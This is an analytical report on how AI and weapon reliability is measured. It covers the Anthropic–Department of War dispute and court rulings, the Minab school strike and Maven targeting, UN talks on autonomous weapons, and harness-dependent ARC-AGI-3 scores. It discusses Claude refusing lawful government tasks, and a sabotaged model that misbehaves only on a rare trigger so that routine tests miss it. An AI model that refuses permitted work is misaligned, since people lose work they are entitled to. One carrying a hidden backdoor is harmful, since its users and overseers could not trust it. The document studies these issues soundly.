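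Few answer keys allow for doubt. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a contest on the European Union's AI Act in which systems lost marks for answering "not necessarily" where the key required "no". A lawyer may consider the hedge more accurate, even if a client who wants a decision finds it useless. In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), models had to classify how later courts treated earlier cases. A model that chose "criticized" instead of "disagreed with" was marked wrong, though a lawyer might accept either.

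Lawyers can grade answers consistently when they have an answer key. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers scored answers against rubrics based on court judgments, with agreement of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that they applied the court's answer in the same way, but not that every competent lawyer would have reached it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a dissenting opinion in an appeal as a sign that experts disagree and that there is no uncontroversial right answer.

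In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) finds that guidance for New York's lawyers and courts calls for error rates that nobody has measured. Williams suggests letting each legal community keep its own reference answers, and regards conflicts between them as a question of institutional authority that better software cannot settle.

A grader needs access to the law, even where the law is clear. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI could find errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. Liu and colleagues add that checking is harder without a subscription to a commercial legal database. The largest of these databases belong to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

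## Anthropic, the Pentagon and fully autonomous weapons

Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers disagreed about how often legal software makes mistakes, but each gave a percentage. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed how far the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without a human. The Department said it could not rely on Anthropic and barred Claude from its supply chain. Two federal courts have reviewed the Department's actions under different laws and reached opposite results. Neither had to decide whether AI is ready to run weapons.

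### The claim and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says that Anthropic's terms for the Department of War had always prohibited two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

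Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused two days later. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

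Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. This suggests judging a weapon by comparing its mistakes with those of soldiers in the same situations, but the statement includes no error rate for either. The claim was about the AI systems of February 2026. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, less than six weeks later, and without a threshold nobody could say whether the claim still held.

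Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mostly about civil liberties and gaps in the law, so better software would not have removed it.

### The Department's case

Hegseth wanted "full, unrestricted access" to Claude for every lawful purpose. At the meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

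The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On this account, the dispute was about who sets the limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon did not have to show that Claude could operate a weapon by itself.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo of 2 March and added to them in two declarations to the court. He made these points:

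- Anthropic's terms would restrict lawful operations and so give the company an operational veto;
- at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban;
- during an active military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude;
- Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press while the negotiations were still going on;
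- Claude was a "black box" in which a hostile supplier could hide biases or backdoors, and Anthropic might disable or alter it in the middle of a battle.

The worry about the telephone call is reasonable, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, describes the call as an offer to allow exceptions. The record does not show whether the executive's question concerned Claude's ability to do the task or the morality of the operation. Amodei told the Department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

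*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the Department's argument without the accusation of hostility. Thayer, who filed a brief on the Department's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of software the military depends on, commanders cannot be sure what the software will do.

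### Two meanings of "reliable"

Anthropic worried that a weapon might attack the wrong target with nobody there to stop it, while the Department worried that a model or a supplier might refuse a lawful task. Making a system more reliable in one of these senses can make it less reliable in the other.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 lawful orders to attack. With its restrictions in place, it refuses 20 difficult orders and gets 5 of the other 980 attacks wrong. If the supplier then removes the restrictions, the model carries out those 20 too and gets half of them wrong.

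| Version of the model | Orders refused | Attacks that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With restrictions | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 5 of 980 (0.5%) |
| Without restrictions | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |

With these invented numbers, the change made the model perfectly reliable if refusals count as failures, but roughly tripled its failure rate if wrong attacks do. The trade-off disappears when a restriction blocks harmless work. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

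No army wants to hit the wrong target, and a refusal by the AI system at the wrong moment could also get people killed. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have agreed to measure both kinds of failure and then argued about how many refusals were worth accepting to prevent one wrong attack.

### What the court record says about testing

Judge Lin's order reviews the evidence at length but mentions no test of Claude in an autonomous weapon, and no acceptable error rate or definition of failure from either side. In emails to Michael, Amodei wrote that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare, citing its training and testing, but the order includes no results. According to an email of 15 January, Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Judge Lin describes this email as detailed, so it may contain specifics that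 the order leaves out.

The Department offered no figures to the contrary. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. He did not call the models unsafe or insecure, or claim that Claude could safely choose targets alone.

Most of the technical evidence in the California case concerns a different matter, Anthropic's control over Claude after delivery. Two of its executives described this in declarations that the government did not rebut:

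- a deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down;
- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Department gives Claude;
- to change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Department must approve;
- before that approval, the Department and outside cloud providers test the model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses.

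One declaration also says that language models can produce answers their makers didn't intend, and that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision. That supports Amodei's general point, but the declaration doesn't say how often such answers occur.

Each side therefore had evidence the other lacked. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude, while the Department had its own test results and a record of real use. The Department could have reported how many lawful tasks it gave Claude and how many Claude refused, which would have provided the failure rate it needed for its argument. Outside the negotiations, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance.

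Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies filed one too. Engineers at rival companies are well placed to judge whether a language model could run a weapon, but Judge Lin cites the California brief only for its warning that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Her decision doesn't appear to rely on any technical views the brief may contain.

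### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California it challenged a designation under a 2010 law on military systems, President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Claude, and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic.

On 26 March Judge Lin suspended all three measures. Her *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* found that they were probably unlawful and were doing Anthropic irreparable harm. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

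The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read this as covering secret acts. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she saw no basis for suspecting that it would commit sabotage.

The Department's technical case had also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic would quite likely alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration discussed only the risk in future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. The Department had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but it didn't claim to have found any.

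The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, whose job was research and engineering, wrote the assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The Patriot scoring had the same weakness, since the programme office and the manufacturer graded their own missile. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

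Judge Lin relied partly on the Department's own tests, since nobody had shown that they would miss a hidden fault. That was fair given the one-sided record, but the tests may be weaker than her reasoning suggests. Prompts that imitate normal work are good for finding common errors, but a saboteur could train a model to misbehave only after a rare trigger. A million clean answers would prove little if none of the prompts contained that trigger. The Department could have made this argument with evidence, but the same argument would have applied to every AI supplier.

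### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the designation under a 2018 law on government purchasing. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The law doesn't require an adversary, which made the Department's task easier.

On 8 April the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

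On 25 September the court upheld the ban by two votes to one. D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, finds "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. It gives three main reasons:

- Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude;
- more than once, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested;
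- a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

The majority also held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the exclusion did not violate the company's right to free speech. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a concern in the opinion about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

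"More than once" is a count of failures that leaves out the number of tasks. Two refusals in 100 tasks would be alarming, but two in 10 million would make Claude more dependable than most software. The CDC's refusals also came from the commercial version, which has safeguards that the Department's version lacks. They show that Anthropic's restrictions can block government work, but they are weak evidence of how often the military would have the same problem.

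The argument about trained restrictions is stronger. Anthropic cannot technically enforce its contract terms on the Department's systems, but its training does affect what Claude will do, and deleting two clauses from the contract would not change that. A customer who depends on Claude in a war has good reason to ask how it will behave, and could learn a lot by testing it on lawful but unpleasant tasks.

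Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "just a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued in her dissent that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would have supported upholding the ban and contradicts her remarks in May, so a "not" is probably missing from the summary.

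### Deference and the black box

American courts give the government considerable latitude, called deference, on national security. Both courts accepted this principle but differed on how much evidence the government needed before deference applied.

Judge Lin wanted the Department to state a reason for suspecting sabotage. On the free speech claim, once Anthropic had shown that its criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. The Department had little evidence, so it lost. The majority in Washington treated the Department's uncertainty about Claude as part of the support for the ban. The judges wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Under that approach, Anthropic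 could win only by showing that the Department's fear was unreasonable, which is very hard when the fear is about a future model.

Judges have decent reasons to defer to the Department. They are not weapons experts, and soldiers could die if the military wrongly trusts a supplier, whereas a supplier that is wrongly excluded mostly loses money. But the Department was also best able to measure refusals, and deference let it win without doing so. The US government had reasoned similarly when it called Soviet test-ban violations likely, but this time the Department could have gathered most of the missing evidence itself.

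The judges who ruled for the Department also stressed how little anyone can see inside a large model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that in May Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Katsas also told Anthropic's lawyer that AI would be totally different in three months, so evidence about the current Claude could not settle the matter.

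The same facts support Amodei. If nobody can predict what a model will do, that is a reason to keep it away from weapons. These facts also apply to the models that replace Claude, as the Department conceded in California. The Department could fairly say that opacity matters more when a supplier has announced that it wants limits on the customer, because that supplier has a motive to build those limits into the model.

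Both sides' positions were defensible, if somewhat awkward. The Department called Claude an unacceptable risk while demanding unrestricted use of it, but a buyer can value a product and distrust its supplier. Anthropic said the Department's tests were good enough to catch hidden faults, yet considered its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Tests that are adequate for intelligence analysis, where a person can check the answer, may be far too weak for a weapon that fires by itself.

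### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the Department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had found both fair.

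Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors unsure what could get them excluded.

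The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

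## Military targeting systems and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out on 27 February 2026. The next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Press reports have blamed the strike partly on too much trust in AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

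### What went wrong in Minab

Bloomberg's account of the causes comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays their findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI contributed. The headline presents AI as the only cause. So does the title of a French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, but its summary lists overuse of Maven alongside faulty intelligence and old images. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also reports ignored warnings.

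These accounts run together at least four possible failures, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible failure | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The data were old | The date of the last image and of the site's entry in the target database |
| The software made a wrong recommendation | What Maven received about the site and what it returned |
| Nobody checked properly | A log of who approved the target, when, and what they looked at |
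| Somebody ignored a warning | The warning itself, its time and its recipient |

Palantir's denial, which Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports, is compatible with most of what the officials told Bloomberg. Old data is easy to confuse with a wrong recommendation. If an out-of-date record listed the school as a military site and Maven passed it on correctly, Palantir could truthfully say that its software had worked, much as the 737 MAX's computer worked as designed when it acted on a bad sensor reading. "Overreliance" would then be a criticism of the people who trusted the output. But a buyer could reasonably have required Maven to warn its users about old images, and under that requirement the same output would be a software failure.

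Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). That is plausible, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts the military gives its model. But human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving saw only the same outdated image.

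The US government has offered little to settle the matter. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that an investigation had begun in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

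Outsiders have a list of causes from unnamed officials but none of the records in the table. Even an accurate list would not show how to divide the blame. If the strike required both an old image and a hurried reviewer, correcting either problem would have saved the school, and each party could point to the other's mistake.

### Counting a targeting system's mistakes

Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If the school were the only mistake in 1,000 strikes, the error rate would be 0.1%, with an upper 95% confidence bound of about 0.5%. But nobody outside the military has a count of any other mistakes, and most would not make the news. For example, a missile might destroy an empty warehouse because an old record lists it as an arms depot, and kill nobody. That strike and the one on the school would also each count as one failure in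 the error rate.

An accuracy figure for the software would need a definition of error as well. Suppose a targeting system recommends 1,000 buildings. It wrongly identifies 50 of them as military sites, and another 30 have stopped being military sites since a satellite last photographed them. Analysts reject 40 of these 80 and none of the other recommendations, so the force attacks 960 buildings, 40 of them wrongly. The maker could report an error rate of 5% (50 of 1,000), an auditor of the recommendations 8% (80 of 1,000), and the military 4.2% (40 of 960). If the maker advertised "95% accuracy", the figure would be true of image recognition but would leave out the 30 outdated records. None of the three figures covers military sites that the system failed to find.

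Human checks also take time, and 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Erfan says the military relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. If each check took two hours, 1,000 targets would fill 250 eight-hour shifts. But planners may have chosen and checked many of the targets weeks earlier, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone looked at the school.

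### When a weapon counts as autonomous

If a person approved the strike on Minab, as Amodei's description implies, UN negotiators would probably not class the system behind it as an autonomous weapon, though it may pose much the same risk as one. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

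The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the weaker agreement on cluster munitions failed in 2011. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked an expert group to draft "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

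*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, examines the definition in the report. The definition covers weapons and other components that work together and can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

On the last day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that this definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". A weapon may fall outside the definition if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon after it, but it stays inside if they give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it chooses which ones to attack.

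Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, meaning those a weapon needs to work. A military weather station that helps a missile battery would not be covered, for example, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change from hour to hour. EJIL: Talk! points out that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

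A network with ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight launchers has 400 possible chains from sensor to launcher. Showing that each chain fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 trials per chain without a failure, or 119,600 in total. Testers could reduce the number of trials by grouping similar chains, but they would have to show that the chains in a group fail in the same way.

### "Reliable" and "predictable" in the drafts

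As far as the published discussion shows, the expert group's drafts addressed reliability only in qualitative terms. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, prohibits using a weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It also says that states "should" conduct tests of their weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The draft contains no failure rate, sample size or rule about who scores the results, and the words "reliable" and "predictable" do not appear in it.

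Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that some participants at a meeting in January noticed that agreed wording on predictability and reliability was missing. In July the chair circulated a draft that restored the words and also called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomes the draft's requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable".

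Delegates then argued about which adjectives to use. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that he removed "adequate" because it was ambiguous, and that he now required a weapon's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. The requirement is still ambiguous without the qualifier, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and somebody has to decide how much unpredictability is acceptable.

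One delegation warned on 2 September that the terms had separate technical meanings. Predictability and reliability do differ, since a weapon that mistakes every bus for a troop carrier is predictable but unreliable.

The same delegation wanted the word "realistic" restored before "simulations", and Mexico agreed. Mexico's delegate said that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat because of algorithmic bias and the limits of these systems (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026).

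The text the group adopted two days later may differ from the July wording. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final text had lost important paragraphs. In den Bosch's own summary of the adopted measures mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

### Two more years of talks

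Governments disagree mainly about whether to write new law. The United States and Russia were among the countries opposing a new binding agreement, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a March Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026).

Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for extra restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. This may be true, but it is a claim about error rates, and the delegate offered none. To support it, Russia would have to compare such weapons with soldiers doing the same tasks. Russia instead put the burden of proof on the countries that want restrictions.

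China's delegate welcomed the report and supported developing rules within the convention, but did not say whether they should be binding.

Many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 that accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations, compared with 42 that had backed a joint statement a year earlier. Austria told the September meeting that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues.

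The Red Cross also considered the July draft a sufficient basis, but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of something that isn't, the Red Cross gives a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns. A camera can identify a tank by its shape, but a bus has the same shape whoever is using it. Outdated intelligence about a building, as in Minab, is a similar problem. If attacks were limited this way, testers wouldn't have to measure how often a weapon classifies such objects correctly.

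Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants every safeguard in a treaty to be a legal requirement. It links an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report doesn't fully reflect the progress made but is enough to start negotiations.

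In November, the convention's review conference had to choose the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. Russia blocked the negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

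Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions. They would avoid the veto, but the largest military powers might again decline to join.

### Legal reviews that stay secret

Many states already have a duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. The December draft repeats the duty for autonomous weapons in almost the same words.

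Whether a rifle is fired at the right target depends largely on the person aiming it. An autonomous weapon does part of the aiming itself, so a reviewer needs to know how often it picks the wrong target, and under which conditions. Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate. It also leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon, which creates the same conflict of interest as when the US Army and Raytheon assessed the Patriot's performance.

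The article does not require states to publish their reviews, and they have several reasons not to. An enemy would learn how to deceive a weapon from a review that describes when it misidentifies targets. The manufacturer may regard the test data as a trade secret. If the weapon later hits a school, a published review could become evidence against the government that approved the weapon.

The December draft would have changed little. It encourages a voluntary exchange of "relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. Türkiye wanted further limits, and before the report was adopted, its delegate stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. The delegate also said that Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, would review weapons under its own obligations.

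The United States isn't a party to the protocol either, but it has its own senior-level review process for autonomous weapons. American law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons. Lawmakers could use a list of approved weapons to question the Pentagon, though the list wouldn't have to show how well any of them performed.

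A review can also become outdated when a weapon's software changes. The December draft calls for a new review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Stop Killer Robots objected that "significant" is too permissive. This is a good objection for machine learning, because the developer may not know whether retraining has had a significant impact until somebody repeats the tests.

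### Does reliability belong to the weapon?

The example of the rifle that jams in sand comes from Nathan Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, which treats reliability as a property of a system, a task and a user together. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether Maven is reliable without knowing who is using it, for what task, and how much time they have.

The argument is stronger for targeting software than for rifles, because software can change how its users behave. Suppose a program is wrong about 4% of targets and its analysts catch three-quarters of the errors, so that 1% of its recommendations lead to wrong strikes. If the maker halves the error rate to 2%, but the analysts come to trust the program and catch only 40% of its errors, 1.2% of recommendations lead to wrong strikes. A test of the program alone would show an improvement, even though wrong strikes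 had become more common. The drafts use the term automation bias for this tendency to trust software too much, and call for states to reduce it.

But if reliability belongs only to the combination, as Wood holds, Palantir can blame the analysts, the analysts can blame the images, and whoever supplied the images can blame the analysts for not checking them. The armed force should be responsible for evidence about the combination, since it chooses the software, trains the staff and sets the pace. It would need the software maker's help, and should demand it before signing the contract. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) describes a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that treats procurement as the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will work together.

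Tests of the software alone are still useful because a bad enough score can show that the software and its user won't be reliable together. If a program misidentifies buses in clear daylight with current images, a careful analyst has to correct it constantly, and a buyer can reject it without testing every possible user. Wood is right, though, that a good score for the software doesn't establish that the combination is reliable.

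### Can any test predict combat?

Some critics go further and argue that war is too unpredictable for any test to be worth much. The M85 bomblet's record supports their argument. It failed roughly ten times as often at three sites in Lebanon as in the Norwegian trial, even though nobody was trying to make it fail. With an autonomous weapon, an enemy will also try to cause failures, by disguising trucks or jamming signals, and will repeat whatever works. These tactics would make future tasks differ from the test tasks, but the formulas for sample size apply only when the two are similar.

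But the conclusion is too strong, because the uncertainty depends on how far real use departs from the test. If a weapon fails at a rate p in the conditions that testers tried and at a rate r elsewhere, and a share q of its real uses falls elsewhere, then

overall failure rate = (1 − q)p + qr

Suppose p is 1%, r is 10% and q is 20%, so that the overall rate is 2.8%. Ten times as many faultless trials might show that p is only 0.1%, but the overall rate would still be about 2.1%. If commanders instead confined the weapon to conditions like those in the test, so that q fell to 1%, the overall rate would be about 1.1% without further trials.

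This is a good argument for the limits in the December draft, which tells states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon carries out by itself. Like the design rules in the cluster munitions treaty, these limits don't require anybody to agree on a failure rate. They are harder to inspect, though, because an update can remove a limit set in software, whereas an inspector can count the bomblets in a shell. Some limits are also hard to enforce. A weapon can detect whether it has left a permitted area, unless its navigation is jammed, but it may not detect that civilians have moved in.

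Simulations let testers try far more conditions than a firing range does, including some too dangerous to stage. Stop Killer Robots nevertheless urges caution about tests based on "realistic simulations". If a simulator's programmers never thought of a particular disguise, the weapon won't be tested against it, however many simulated attacks they run. Testers can look for such gaps by having a separate team try to deceive the weapon and by comparing the simulator's predictions with live trials.

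During the final session of the expert group, the UN's disarmament research institute ran workshops in which delegates worked through realistic combat scenarios and related questions about the law of war. If scoring rules were added, rival states could test their own weapons on the same scenarios without sharing source code, though they would still have to trust each other's reported scores.

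## Different scores for the same AI model

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran the model in two setups. It scored 100% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, which is the same for every company. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's results, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that the model reached 100% only with a special setup.

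Armies publish almost nothing about how their targeting software performs in tests. AI companies publish scores with every new model, but a score means little to a reader who doesn't know how the testers got it.

### What a test setup contains

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. The test setup, which engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how it handles a long history, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Testers also choose the wording of the instructions and how much reasoning the model may do.

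Memory matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3. At each step, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no rules or stated goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a score of 70.3% does not mean it solved 70.3% of the games.

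In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the low score puzzled the company because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its engineers blamed two features of the standard setup, which IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains. The setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plans behind them. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

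Outside researchers Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, which brought the number of scores for GPT-5.6 Sol to at least four. They had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened in the game, and use the program to plan their moves.

| Games | Test setup | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
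|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| Public | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
| Public | Zeng and colleagues' | 95.4% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two attempts raises a score even if the second is no better on average. For example, an agent that solves a game half the time will solve it at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. But this effect can't explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

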